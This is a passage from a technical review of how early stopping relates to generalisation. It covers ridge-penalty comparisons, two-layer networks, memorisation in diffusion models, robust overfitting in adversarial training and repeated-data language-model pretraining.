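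Under this matching, Ali and colleagues prove that the stopped model's excess risk is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression when the inputs are fixed, by comparing the two formulas one direction at a time. For fresh inputs, they prove the same bound on average over true weight vectors that are equally likely to point in any direction. If both methods are also tuned optimally, the ratio lies between 1 and 1.22. In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 dimensions, it was 1.004.

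They also show that the correspondence can be exact. A model stopped at time *t* is the unique solution of a penalised problem whose penalty in a direction of curvature λ is

$$\frac{\lambda}{e^{\lambda t}-1}$$

In the worked example at *t* = 5, this penalty is about 0.007 in the strong direction and 0.195 in each weak one, while ridge regression with μ = 0.2 penalises all directions equally. Ridge therefore fits only 83% of the strong direction, whereas the stopped model fits 99.3%. The excess risk is 0.037 for ridge and 0.012 for the stopped model. Even with the best penalty, ridge has an excess risk of about 0.025, more than twice that of the best stopped model.

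*Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) shows that stopping also has an advantage without the assumption that all directions of the true weights are equally likely. It proves that, if the data follow a linear model with a bounded signal-to-noise ratio, some stopped model always has an excess risk at most a constant factor times that of ridge regression. In some problems, the stopped model's excess risk also shrinks at a faster rate as data accumulate, even when the ridge penalty is ideal. Ridge regression can still be better by a constant factor. In Boncoraglio and Zdeborová's model, wherever stopping helps, the best ridge penalty gives a slightly lower test error than the best stopping time.

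For logistic regression there is no formula for the path, but a looser comparison holds for any smooth convex loss. Let *w* be the weights after *T* steps of gradient descent from zero, with a small enough step size η. Let *u* be the minimiser of the training loss *L* plus (μ/2)‖*u*‖², with μ = 1/(η*T*). Each step brings the weights closer to any point whose loss is lower than the loss after that step. Summing over the steps gives

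$$L(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-u\|^2\le L(u)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|u\|^2$$

Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, give a short proof of this and extend it to other training methods. The penalised loss has its minimum at *u* and rises at least as fast as (μ/2) times the squared distance from it, so

$$L(u)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|u\|^2+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w-u\|^2\le L(w)+\frac{\mu}{2}\|w\|^2$$

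Adding the two lines gives ‖*w* − *u*‖² ≤ ½‖*w*‖². In their paper on logistic regression, Wu and colleagues conclude that the stopped weights and the penalised solution are at most 45 degrees apart, and that the stopped weights are between 0.585 and 3.415 times as long as the penalised solution.

This holds at every stopping time, but it constrains predictions only weakly. If the inputs are spread equally in all directions, two linear classifiers whose weight vectors are 45 degrees apart disagree on a quarter of them. A guarantee for the penalised solution therefore does not automatically apply to the stopped model, although Wu and colleagues note that their own proofs adapt easily from one to the other.

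On linearly separable data, the stopped and penalised weights both approach the maximum-margin direction. Wu and colleagues prove that the distance between them also shrinks to zero, for a suitable matching of penalties to stopping times, if the examples that determine the margin span the whole training set. Their counterexample without this condition has two training points, (γ, 0) and (γ, γ₂), where 0 < γ₂ < γ < 1 and both labels are +1. Both points lie equally close to the maximum-margin boundary, but the first alone determines it. The distance between the two solutions then grows without limit, whatever penalty is matched to each stopping time.

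However, the distance grows very slowly. Its lower bound is of order ln ln ‖*w*‖, which is only about 2.6 when the weights have length one million. The counterexample rules out an exact equivalence, but the two classifiers make nearly the same decisions late in training.

### How far the penalty goes as an explanation

Comparing early stopping with a penalty partly supports the view that the end point of training explains generalisation, because the inequality above shows why weights that start at zero and train for a short time have a small norm. But the inequality comes from adding up the effects of each step, so this defence relies mainly on an explanation based on the path of training.

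The match between early stopping and a penalty does not save the claim that Chatterjee and Zielinski dispute, because that claim concerns the solution of the problem that training solves. The loss in the worked example has no penalty, and its only stationary point has an excess risk of 1.01. The penalised problems that match *t* = 5 and *t* = 50 have different solutions, and only the stopping time selects between them. As training continues, the matching penalty shrinks to zero and the model loses its protection against noise.

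The reply also depends on convexity, which neural networks lack, and it does not cover every training method even for linear models. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* gives a problem where SGD that sees each example once beats full-batch gradient descent at every stopping time, including convergence. With *n* training examples, one direction carries the signal and at least *n*² very weak directions carry none. Ignoring constant factors, with 10,000 examples the excess risk is at least 0.16 for gradient descent and at most 0.001 for SGD, even with noiseless labels. Gradient descent reuses its examples and fits part of each label through the weak directions. SGD uses a new example at each step, and fitting earlier labels through the weak directions does not help predict the new one.

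The penalty also cannot explain why some data sets are easier to learn than others, because in linear regression it depends on the stopping time and the training inputs but not on the labels. Suppose the signal in the worked example lay in one of the weak directions instead of the strong one, with the same effect on the labels. At *t* = 5, the penalty, the degrees of freedom and the gap of 0.117 would not change. But the model would have learned only 5% of the weight that carries the signal, and its excess risk would be about 0.92 instead of 0.012.

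## Two-layer networks and diffusion models: learning first, overfitting later

A linear model uses fixed features of its inputs, but a neural network can learn useful features during training. In some networks this learning finishes long before overfitting begins, so the best model appears well before convergence. The clearest examples are diffusion models, which generate images. In theory, a perfectly converged diffusion model would copy its training images.

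### Feature learning and overfitting in a two-layer network

Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analyse a network with one hidden layer of *m* units:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}a_i\,\sigma(w_i\cdot x)$$

Each of the *m* units takes a weighted sum of the *d* inputs with weights *w_i*, applies a fixed nonlinear function σ, and adds to the output with weight *a_i*. The inputs are Gaussian noise. Each label is φ(*u·x*) plus random noise with standard deviation τ, where *u* is a single hidden direction and φ is a nonlinear function. The units have to turn towards *u* to predict well. Gradient flow on the squared loss trains both layers while keeping every *w_i* at length 1. The number of examples *n* grows in proportion to *md*, the number of first-layer weights. In the main examples *n* is 0.3*md*, so the network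 has enough freedom to fit the noise.

Fitting noise requires large output weights. By a theorem of Peter Bartlett, their average size must reach at least about τ√(*n*/*d*), ignoring a constant that depends on σ. With *n* = 0.3*md* and τ = 0.3, that is about 1.6 for 100 hidden units and 16 for 10,000. If the output weights start near 1, a wide network therefore cannot fit the noise until they have grown a great deal. Montanari and Urbani's theory predicts three stages:

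| Training time | Output weights | Gap | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of order 1, whatever the width | near their starting size | negligible | falls as the units turn towards *u* |
| Between 1 and *m* | growing, but far below √*m* | small | roughly constant |
| Of order *m* and beyond | of order √*m* | large | rises as the network fits the noise |

In the late stage the units also turn away from *u*, which Montanari and Urbani call feature unlearning. For one of their examples, with τ = 0.3, the formulas give a test loss of 0.578 at the start and 0.045 at the end of feature learning. No model can do better than 0.045, which is half the variance of the noise. After the network has fitted all the noise, its test loss is between 0.13 and 0.15, no better than that of the best linear predictor (0.128). The range of 0.13 to 0.15 comes from a formula for networks whose output weights are large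 from the start, but Montanari and Urbani's numerical results suggest that it also applies here.

The starting weights matter as much as the stopping time. If the output weights start at order √*m*, the network learns little more than the best linear approximation, then fits the noise without turning its units towards *u*.

### What is proved about the two-layer network

The three stages rest on an approximation. The error on each training example is a random function of the weights, which Montanari and Urbani replace with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. When *n* and *d* are large, this gives a closed set of equations for a few averages, such as the size of the output weights and how closely the units point towards *u*. They solve these equations numerically and by approximations for large *m*. Simulations of SGD on real two-layer networks with 200-dimensional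 inputs agree well with the solutions.

Without the approximation, they prove that if σ is bounded then, with high probability,

$$\text{gap}\le\frac{C\,(a_0+a_1t)^2}{\sqrt m}$$

where *a*₀ is the starting size of the output weights, and *C* and *a*₁ do not depend on *m*. The output weights grow at most linearly with time, and a network with small output weights has little capacity to fit noise. The gap is therefore small as long as *t* is much smaller than *m*^(1/4). For 10,000 hidden units this covers times well below 10, whereas the approximate theory puts the onset of overfitting at around 10,000. They also prove that, for a still shorter time, the network closely follows simple equations in which the training and test losses are equal. The theorems do not cover the late rise in test loss or the loss of the learned features.

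The proved bound supports Chatterjee and Zielinski's position because it explains a small generalisation gap without reference to convergence. Like explanations based on small norms, it relies on the size of the weights, but it applies to the weights at each moment of training and derives their size from the training path.

According to the approximate theory, overfitting starts later in wider networks when the ratio of examples to weights is fixed. Because the number of examples then grows with the width, this does not mean that adding units to a network delays overfitting on a given training set.

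Networks can also lose features without overfitting, as Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi (2026) show in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*. They train a similar network with SGD on fresh examples at every step, so it never fits the noise in the same example twice. In the limit of infinite width, two quantities, the alignment with *u* and the output weights, describe the network. The alignment changes quickly at first, then drifts slowly together with the output weights, either growing or fading to zero. A strong leading nonlinear term in the rule that generates the labels tends to make it fade, and larger initial output weights counteract this. In the limiting equations, both quantities move down the gradient of the test loss, so the test loss keeps falling even as the alignment fades.

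### Why a perfectly trained diffusion model copies its training images

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, the computer adds Gaussian noise of varying strength to a training image, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy image. The loss is the average squared error of the prediction. To generate a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of it at a time.

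Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, and ignore the slight shrinking of the image that usually goes with it. The lowest possible training loss belongs to a predictor that treats the training images *x*₁, …, *x_n* as the only images in existence. Given a noisy image *z*, its estimate of the clean one is a weighted average of the training images:

$$\hat x(z)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\omega_k x_k,\qquad \omega_k=\frac{e^{-\|z-x_k\|^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_j e^{-\|z-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2}}$$

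A training set might contain two single-pixel images, with values −1 and +1. If a noisy pixel has value 0.2 and the noise level is σ = 1, the estimate of the clean pixel is 0.197, because the noisy pixel could easily have come from either image. With σ = 0.2, the estimate is 0.9999, because +1 is now far more likely. Generation ends at very low noise, so with these estimates it always ends at one of the training images. If real pixels were spread evenly between −1 and +1, the right estimate at σ = 0.2 would be about 0.2.

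A sufficiently flexible network that reaches the global minimum of its training loss therefore produces only copies of its training images. In supervised learning, by contrast, a model that fits every noisy label can still predict well, which is called benign overfitting. *Benign Overfitting Does Not Occur in Diffusion Models* (Farghly, Dupuis and colleagues, 2026) proves that diffusion models have almost no counterpart to this. Whatever the architecture, the learned function cannot be close to both the training optimum and the true optimum unless the number of training images is exponential in the dimension of the data.

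In one version of the theorem, the number of images must be at least (8σ√*d*)^(−*d′*/2), where σ is the lowest noise level in training, *d* is the number of pixel values, and *d′* is the intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which the images vary. With σ = 0.0045 and *d* = 100, this requires about 27,000 images if *d′* = 20 and about 750 million if *d′* = 40, provided σ is small enough for the theorem to apply. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values each, the formula gives no useful minimum at the same σ, so the theorem is more useful for its generality than for its numerical bounds.

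### Two training times

If the converged model is so bad, something must keep practical diffusion models from reaching it. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, looked for the cause in the course of training. Their training sets contained 128 to 32,768 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. They did not add altered copies of the images. Their main network was a U-Net, a standard convolutional network for processing images, with 4 million weights. They trained it using SGD with momentum at a constant step size, in batches of at most 512, for at least two million steps.

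At 40 points in each run, they generated 10,000 images. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower when the two match better. They counted a generated image as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

The FID reached its lowest level after about 100,000 steps, whatever the number of training images. Copies began to appear much later in the larger training sets, at about 300 steps per training image. These two figures imply the following timetable:

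| Training images | Good images from step | Copies from step |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 100,000 | 38,000 |
| 1,024 | 100,000 | 307,000 |
| 8,192 | 100,000 | 2.5 million |
| 32,768 | 100,000 | 9.8 million |

With fewer than about 330 training images, the diffusion model starts copying them before it generates good images. Above that number, training can be stopped after the generated images become good but before copying starts, and this interval widens as the training set grows. With 1,024 training images, none of the generated images were copies at 190,000 steps, but 47.2% were at 1.62 million.

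The generalisation gap followed the same pattern. At a low noise level, the training and test losses were almost identical at first, but later the training loss kept falling while the test loss rose. The losses always separated somewhat before copies appeared. With 32,768 images, the losses were still close after 11 million steps.

Repetition alone does not explain why copying starts later on larger training sets. It could have explained the results with batches of 512, because at 300 steps per training image each image has appeared about 150,000 times, whatever the size of the training set. Bonnaire and colleagues therefore trained on 128 to 512 images with full batches, so that after a given number of steps every image in every run had appeared equally often. The onset of copying was still proportional to the number of images. The same was true with the Adam optimiser and full batches on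 artificial data, although both training times were much shorter.

Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, confirmed the proportionality on CIFAR-10, but their results on batch size are harder to reconcile with the full-batch test. They trained with Adam on 2,048 to 16,384 images, in batches of 16 to 128. Doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before overfitting, so overfitting began after a roughly fixed number of passes through the data. If that relation held up to the full batch, overfitting would begin after the same number of steps for every training set, but Bonnaire and colleagues found that it did not. The effect of batch size may level off once the batches are large enough, but neither paper tests the whole range from 16 to the full set.

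Marion and Wu consider it largely settled that large diffusion models rarely copy their training images because copying would take longer than anyone would reasonably train. If the figure of 300 steps per image also held for ImageNet's 1.3 million images, copying would start after about 390 million steps.

### Fast and slow directions

The explanation extends a result from linear regression, where gradient flow fits directions of high curvature first. Learning a general property of faces, such as the position of the eyes, lowers the loss on every training image. Learning a correction that pulls noisy inputs towards one particular image lowers only that image's share of the average loss, which is 1/*n* for *n* training images. The curvature in the direction of that correction therefore shrinks as the training set grows.

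Suppose a general direction has curvature 1 and an image-specific direction has curvature 10/*n*, where *n* is the number of training images. Gradient descent fits 63% of the general direction by *t* = 1, regardless of *n*. Fitting 63% of the image-specific direction takes until *t* = 100 with 1,000 images and until *t* = 1,000 with 10,000.

Bonnaire and colleagues derived such a split for a two-layer network with a fixed random first layer, trained on Gaussian data. Its training equation is linear, so they could calculate all the curvatures in the limit of large dimensions. When the network has many more weights than examples, the curvatures that matter form two separate groups. Fitting the fast group lowers the training and test losses together, with no gap between them. Fitting the slow group lowers the training loss and raises the test loss, on a time scale proportional to *n*.

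Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *First Learn, Then Memorize*, traced the slow group to the repeated use of each image in diffusion training, with different noise each time. In their kernel model, training on a single noisy copy of each image is ordinary regression, and only the fast group exists. With several copies, a group of slow directions appears that distinguishes between noisy versions of the same image. Fitting these directions leaves an error that does not shrink as the number of images grows, whereas if training stops at the best time, the error tends to zero.

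They also changed the supposed cause directly. In a U-Net trained on 256 CelebA images, they added a weight penalty that held back every direction slower than the 256th. With the penalty, the network produced no copies in 10,000 steps and its test loss was no worse, whereas about half of the images were copies without it. This is stronger evidence than the matching time scales, and it comes from a network whose features change during training, a case the theory does not cover. It also means that copying is not inevitable at the end of training if the loss includes a suitable penalty.

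This account resembles Chatterjee's theory of coherent gradients because training is fastest along directions that many examples support. But it relies on the curvature of the loss, so its success does not show that the coherence measure α predicts when copying begins.

### Larger models and other data

Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) independently found the same pattern in much larger networks in *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*. They trained U-Nets with about 500 million weights on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 images. The training time at the onset of copying was again roughly proportional to the number of images. After 262,144 steps, 1% of the generated images were copies for the largest training set, compared with 100% for the smaller ones. The model trained on 16,384 images reached its best FID, 5.4, at the onset of copying, when it had produced no copies.

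Another of their experiments shows how little the stopped model depends on its training examples. They trained two models on separate sets of 2,048 CelebA images, then generated images from both using the same random noise. Until copying began, the two models' images were nearly identical. They then diverged, and each model's images became more like its own training set. In terms of algorithmic stability, replacing the entire training set barely changed the model in the early phase.

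Favero and colleagues found the same proportionality in a text model with 165 million weights, trained on 64 to 1,024 Wikipedia passages, and in Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, which they trained further on a small set of images. They also showed that in a kernel model the time to learn the general pattern does not depend on the number of examples, whereas the time to fit the image-specific part grows at least in proportion to that number.

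However, early stopping does not guarantee a good model. Favero and colleagues also trained a model on strings from an artificial grammar with several levels of rules. With a moderate number of examples, the model had learned only the lowest levels when copying began. It needed more examples to learn the whole grammar before copying began.

A single stopping time may also suit some kinds of image better than others. *The Interplay of Data Structure and Imbalance in the Learning Dynamics* (Nicoletti, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analyses a random-feature model on data with several classes and compares it with U-Nets trained on FashionMNIST. The model learned the classes with the most internal variation first and also memorised them first, although large differences in the number of examples per class could reverse this order. A model can therefore copy training images of one class while still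 generating another poorly.

### Overfitting without copying

Overfitting the training loss and copying the training images need not happen together. In *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models*, Latourelle-Vigeant, Chewi and colleagues (2026) study the training of a kernel model with about as many training images as dimensions *d*. The model behaves like a very wide network whose features stay fixed. They find three phases of training at a fixed noise level.

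Up to a time of order *d*, the model learns the covariance of the data, which measures how strongly the pixels vary together, starting with the strongest patterns. The test loss is lowest in this phase. At times that grow like a higher power of *d*, the training loss approaches zero because the model makes narrow corrections around each training image. For typical new inputs, it now treats the whole image as noise and has lost the covariance it had learned. The model reaches the exact minimiser of the training loss, and so copies the training images, only at times that grow faster than any power of *d*.

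In the middle phase, the model reproduces neither the data distribution nor the training set. The generation process almost never comes close enough to a training image for the narrow corrections to have any effect, so the model produces Gaussian noise patterns. If noise makes up 10% of the variance of a noisy image and the pixels have variance 1 on average, the formulas give a test loss of 9 in the middle phase and 18 after copying begins. An untrained model that always predicts zero noise has a test loss of 1.

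This theory refines the picture of two training times but cannot explain all the experimental results. At best, the kernel model can generate Gaussian images with roughly the right covariance, so it cannot produce faces. It also predicts that copying starts much later than it does in the U-Nets, where the time is proportional to the number of images. Bonnaire and colleagues did see a short delay between the widening gap and the first copies, which is at least in the direction the theory predicts.

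Marion and Wu also found that image quality and training loss do not always improve together. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the distance between generated and real images fell, rose and then fell again while the training loss was already low. The pattern was the same for training and test images, so the gap between the two distances could not reveal it. They did not see it in similar experiments on ImageNet and leave its cause open. They point out that a model that copies its training images can score well on such distances, because the copies have the same overall statistics as real images. For diffusion models, therefore, a good image-quality score does not rule out copying, and a small gap between training and test scores does not show that the model has generalised.

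### Limited capacity

Besides early stopping, limited network size might keep diffusion models from copying their training data. A network with too few weights cannot represent the exact minimiser, so it will not copy however long it trains. Bonnaire and colleagues accept this explanation for training sets above a certain size, which depends on the network and the data. In their random-feature model, this threshold is the number of hidden units. Above it, the test loss still exceeds the training loss at the end of training, but by much less.

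Farghly and colleagues trained U-Nets of different sizes to convergence, where early stopping explains least, to test the effect of capacity. On a subset of CIFAR-10, the smallest networks produced poor images, the medium-sized ones generalised, and the largest copied training images. Test loss followed the classical U-shaped curve as the network grew, without the second descent that often appears in supervised learning. For the medium-sized networks, limited capacity can explain good generalisation at convergence without reference to the training path.

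The same explanation fails for the larger networks, which also generalise for a time. Favero and colleagues' networks had enough capacity to produce only copies of a small training set, yet similar networks generated new images before they began copying, so the explanation for these networks has to include training time.

Researchers disagree about how capacity changes the window for early stopping. Bonnaire and colleagues compared U-Nets with 1, 4 and 16 million weights and found that doubling the width roughly halved both the time needed to generate good images and the time before the network began copying its training images. The smallest training set that leaves a usable window would then be about the same for all three. In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026), which uses artificial data, wider networks took slightly longer to produce valid samples and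 memorised much sooner, so the window shrank. A network of width 4,096 had memorised over 95% of its training examples within 4,000 epochs, whereas one of width 256 had memorised barely 10% after 100,000.

Marion and Wu varied the size of their networks from 3 million to 201 million weights. The larger networks began to copy sooner but produced better images before that point. More data also improved the best quality, but it delayed copying. The ratio of capacity to data therefore cannot predict both a model's quality and its tendency to copy.

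### Large step sizes

The rival explanation closest to the end-point view is that gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum whose sharpness exceeds 2/η, where η is the step size. In the one-pixel example, the exact minimiser's estimate switches from −1 to +1 around zero with a slope of 1/σ², which is 1 at σ = 1, 25 at σ = 0.2 and 400 at σ = 0.05. Functions that change this abruptly typically correspond to sharp minima. Marion and Wu describe their earlier proof, with Gérard Biau and Claire Boyer, that a large enough step size keeps gradient descent from converging to the copying solution.

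If the step size is that large, a diffusion model can train indefinitely without copying its training data, because gradient descent cannot reach the solutions that copy. This is an alternative to early stopping, but only if the step size is large enough in practice. Bonnaire and colleagues kept the step size constant throughout training, and their networks still copied.

In Marion and Wu's experiments, larger step sizes delayed copying and improved the best image quality, even after allowing for the faster progress that larger steps bring. The largest step size was close to the point where training breaks down. Smaller batches also improved the best quality. Both effects would be expected from the stability limits, but they appeared during training, before copying began, and had little influence afterwards. Marion and Wu note that the stability argument describes only the solution at the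 end of training, so it does not explain why the intermediate models were better.

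## Does the gap always grow? Repeated data and late improvement

Long training harms diffusion models, which end up copying their training images. In classifiers and language models, the gap, the test loss and the test accuracy can move in different directions late in training, and sometimes all three improve. So whether a network stopped early has a smaller gap than a converged one, as Chatterjee and Zielinski assume it typically does, depends on the kind of training.

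### Image classifiers that train against attacks

An attacker can often make a network misclassify an image by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would not notice. Adversarial training defends against such attacks by training the network on altered images. Each training image is given the small change that raises the loss most, usually found with a few steps of gradient ascent on the pixels. A network's robust error is its error rate on images that an attacker has altered in this way.

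Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test error rises late in training, which they call robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Robust test error was lowest shortly after the first cut in step size at epoch 100, then rose by eight percentage points while robust training loss kept falling. Robust overfitting occurred on every data set they tried.

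| Data set | Largest change per colour value | Lowest robust test error (%) | Robust test error at the end (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 8 | 39.0 | 45.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 71.9 | 78.6 |
| ImageNet | 4 | 62.7 | 85.5 |

The lowest values are slightly optimistic because Rice and colleagues picked them using the test set, but chance could not explain a difference of eight points on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. Smoother step-size schedules gave smoother curves with the same late rise, and changing the size of the network did not prevent it. Weight penalties and data augmentation reduced the damage, but neither clearly beat stopping early. Only training with extra unlabelled images did better, and only at some epochs.

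Early stopping also accounted for much of the field's apparent progress. TRADES, a newer method, had a reported robust error of 43.4%, but the original method matched that figure when Rice and colleagues stopped its training early. When they trained TRADES to the end, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

Robust overfitting is strong practical evidence for the argument from early stopping. The best network appears while the training loss is still falling, and it has a smaller gap and a lower robust error than the final network. According to *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025), the effect is severe when the attacker can change colour values by up to 8 and much milder when the limit is 2.

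Work from 2026 suggests that the late damage is specific to robustness. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) found that 10.2% of test images lost their robustness between the best and last checkpoints of standard adversarial training. The network could still classify unaltered versions of these images, so it had kept the general features of the classes and lost only the safety margin around them. Muon, a newer optimiser, did not prevent late overfitting in *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (2026), although networks trained with it became robust much faster than those trained with SGD.

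A different training objective can remove the gap, however. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method in which the simulated attacker maximises a quantity that tracks misclassification more closely than the usual loss. On CIFAR-10, the last and best checkpoints of a network trained this way performed about equally well.

### Fresh and reused images

In ordinary classification, test loss can rise without the classifier getting worse, as Soudry and colleagues' long CIFAR-10 run showed. This happens because each remaining mistake adds more to the loss as the network becomes more confident. Suppose a yes-or-no classifier gets 88 of 100 test images right and gives every answer a probability of 0.9. After more training it gets 90 right, but gives every answer a probability of 0.9999. Its average loss rises from 0.37 to 0.92.

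The soft-error avoids this problem because it is one minus the probability that the network gives to the correct label, so it cannot exceed 1. In the example it falls from 0.20 to 0.10. *The Deep Bootstrap Framework* (Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi, 2020) used it to measure how much worse a network performs when it trains on the same images repeatedly.

The experiment required far more images than CIFAR-10 contains, so the researchers generated six million similar ones with a diffusion model and labelled them with an accurate classifier. One network trained on 50,000 of these images for up to 100 epochs. An identical network trained for the same number of steps but never reused an image, going through up to five million in all. Training stopped early if the first network's training error reached 1%.

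The two networks finished with nearly the same test soft-error, although one had seen a hundred times as many different images. The result held for standard architectures at several step sizes, and the difference was often within three percentage points for 500 randomly chosen convolutional networks. The network that reused its images could have a large gap, but this was because its training error fell, and reusing images hardly worsened its test performance.

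Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that a network generalises well if it learns quickly from an endless supply of new data. They compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one that can represent all the same functions. Both reached almost zero training error on 50,000 images, but the convolutional network did much better on test images. The same difference appeared when each network saw only new images, so explaining it does not require an implicit bias towards better solutions among those that fit the data.

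This favours explanations based on the training path, within limits. The comparison stops when the training error reaches 1%, so it does not cover later training. The two networks also differ greatly in test loss, because the one that reuses images becomes far more confident. Reuse worsened performance more with small training sets and without data augmentation. Nakkiran and colleagues add that it can do a lot of harm in linear regression and in networks whose test error rises and then falls again.

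### One pass over fresh text

Large language models usually train on each piece of text about once, minimising the cross-entropy of their next-token predictions. During the first pass, the loss on each batch is computed before the model has trained on that text, so on average it equals the same model's loss on held-out text. The training curve is therefore in effect a test curve, provided that the text contains few duplicates.

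After a gradient step on a batch, the model predicts that batch slightly better than new text, but a single step among very many has little lasting effect. Nakkiran and colleagues note that all models have a small gap when they train on a billion or more examples, and that models such as GPT-3 are too small to fit their training sets.

Training therefore ends when the available computing runs out. A model with *N* weights that trains on *D* tokens needs about 6*ND* arithmetic operations. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) found experimentally that training on about 25 fresh tokens per weight made the best use of a given amount of computing. For a billion weights, that means 25 billion tokens and 1.5 × 10²⁰ operations. The training loss would keep falling with more text, so such a model counts as stopped early, and its small generalisation gap cannot come from reaching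 a stationary point.

The guarantee for a single pass of SGD, which held even on Dauber and colleagues' problem, does not extend to a second pass. Vansover-Hager, Koren and Livni (2025), in *Rapid Overfitting of Multi-Pass Stochastic Gradient Descent in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, study convex losses that may have sharp corners. With *n* examples and a step size of about 1/√*n*, the single-pass guarantee is an excess test loss of order 1/√*n*, which is the best possible. In problems that they construct, with more dimensions than examples, the excess after two or more passes is of order

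$$\frac{1}{\eta T}+\eta\sqrt{T}$$

where *T* is the total number of steps, until it reaches a constant. With 10,000 examples and a step size of 0.01, the excess is about 0.01 after one pass, ignoring constants, but after two passes the formula gives 1.4, which is as bad as the loss can get.

They also prove that after one pass, a model can have the best test loss that can be guaranteed while its training loss is far above the minimum. The training and test losses then differ greatly, so the size of the gap cannot explain why one pass works. The usual proof that one pass works relies on each example being new when SGD uses it, which stops being true when the second pass begins.

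### Repeated text

Developers may run out of new text before they run out of computing power, so researchers have measured how real language models respond to repeated text. A second pass does far less harm than in the worst case. Chai and Xiong compared models trained on repeated text with same-sized models trained on fresh text, and found that a second-pass token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. With more passes, the held-out loss eventually rises.

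In one experiment, models of different sizes were trained on the same billion tokens of web text, with a separate copy for each number of passes through the data. *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining* (Yang, Miao and Bordelon, 2026) reports a similar experiment on smaller amounts of web text, in which training loss kept falling after held-out loss had begun to rise. Neither experiment used weight decay or dropout, which randomly switches off units during training.

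| Experiment | Different tokens | Model weights | Passes at lowest held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 127 million | 15.3 |
| Chai and Xiong | 1 billion | 2 billion | 3.6 |
| Chai and Xiong | 2.5 per weight | 23 million to 1.2 billion | 3.7 to 4.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 11 million | 21 |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 million | 680 million | 6 |

Larger models overfit sooner on a fixed amount of text, but hardly sooner if the text grows with the model. Chai and Xiong found that one ratio accounts for most of this. The ratio, *z*, is the number of extra passes times the number of weights, divided by the number of different tokens. Compared with training on the same amount of fresh text, repetition raises the held-out loss by about 0.02 × *z*^1.07 bits per byte. For a billion weights and five billion tokens, four passes raise it by about 0.012 and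 sixteen by about 0.066. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) also finds that this penalty grows more than proportionally with the ratio of model size to text. It adds that the model still learns from repeated tokens, so the held-out loss starts to rise only when the penalty outgrows that benefit.

Experiments give conflicting results on how more text affects a model of fixed size. When Yang and colleagues went from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the best number of passes fell from 14 to 9, although the number of steps rose. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports the opposite for models that learn by filling in hidden tokens. Across its 24,000 runs, more text delayed overfitting, but the held-out loss always rose eventually. Yang and colleagues used a constant step size and took each best point from a single run, which may explain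 part of the difference.

How much the loss rises also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a model of 59 million weights on each of seven sources. After sixteen passes, its loss on computer code was 0.16 bits per byte above the minimum, while its loss on books had not risen. The loss tended to rise faster on sources with less varied tokens.

When very little text is available, training on it repeatedly can raise validation loss substantially. *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026) trained models on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. For a model with 134 million weights, validation loss fell to a minimum of 4.97 nats per token (cross-entropy with natural logarithms) after about five passes through the data, then rose to 7.80 after 32. Replacing some tokens with random ones lowered the final loss to 6.42.

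Other forms of regularisation also delay or soften the rise. One is to split the text into tokens differently on each pass. In Chai and Xiong's tests, this cut the rise in loss between four and sixteen passes from 0.22 to 0.05 bits per byte, but slightly raised the loss of models trained for four passes or fewer. They also cite evidence that weight decay reduces the harm from repeating data. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a model with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million when both trained on 200 million tokens with a standard recipe. Chai and Xiong note that the loss can keep falling as models grow when strong weight decay is combined with an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged.

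Yang and colleagues explain why averaging helps by analysing a linear model on fixed random features. When the model has as many weights as examples, its expected test loss eventually grows like the square root of the training time, even with noiseless labels. All of this growth comes from differences between models with different random features, so averaging *E* models divides it by *E*. Yang and Chaudhari's gap equation gives the same square-root growth for linear regression with noisy labels. In the language-model experiments, four averaged models had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one model of twice the width, which took the same amount of computing to train. The best stopping point also came about 1.5 times as late.

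Chai and Xiong also found a case where a small gap goes with a bad model. They divided the training text into blocks and repeated each block several times in a row before moving to the next, instead of going through the whole text several times. This raised the held-out loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte but almost removed the gap between held-out and training loss. Presumably the models had forgotten the earlier blocks and so predicted them about as badly as new text.

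Results from training on repeated text mostly support the claim that models stopped early typically have a smaller gap, but the early passes, where the gap is smallest, don't produce the best model.

### Test error that falls a second time

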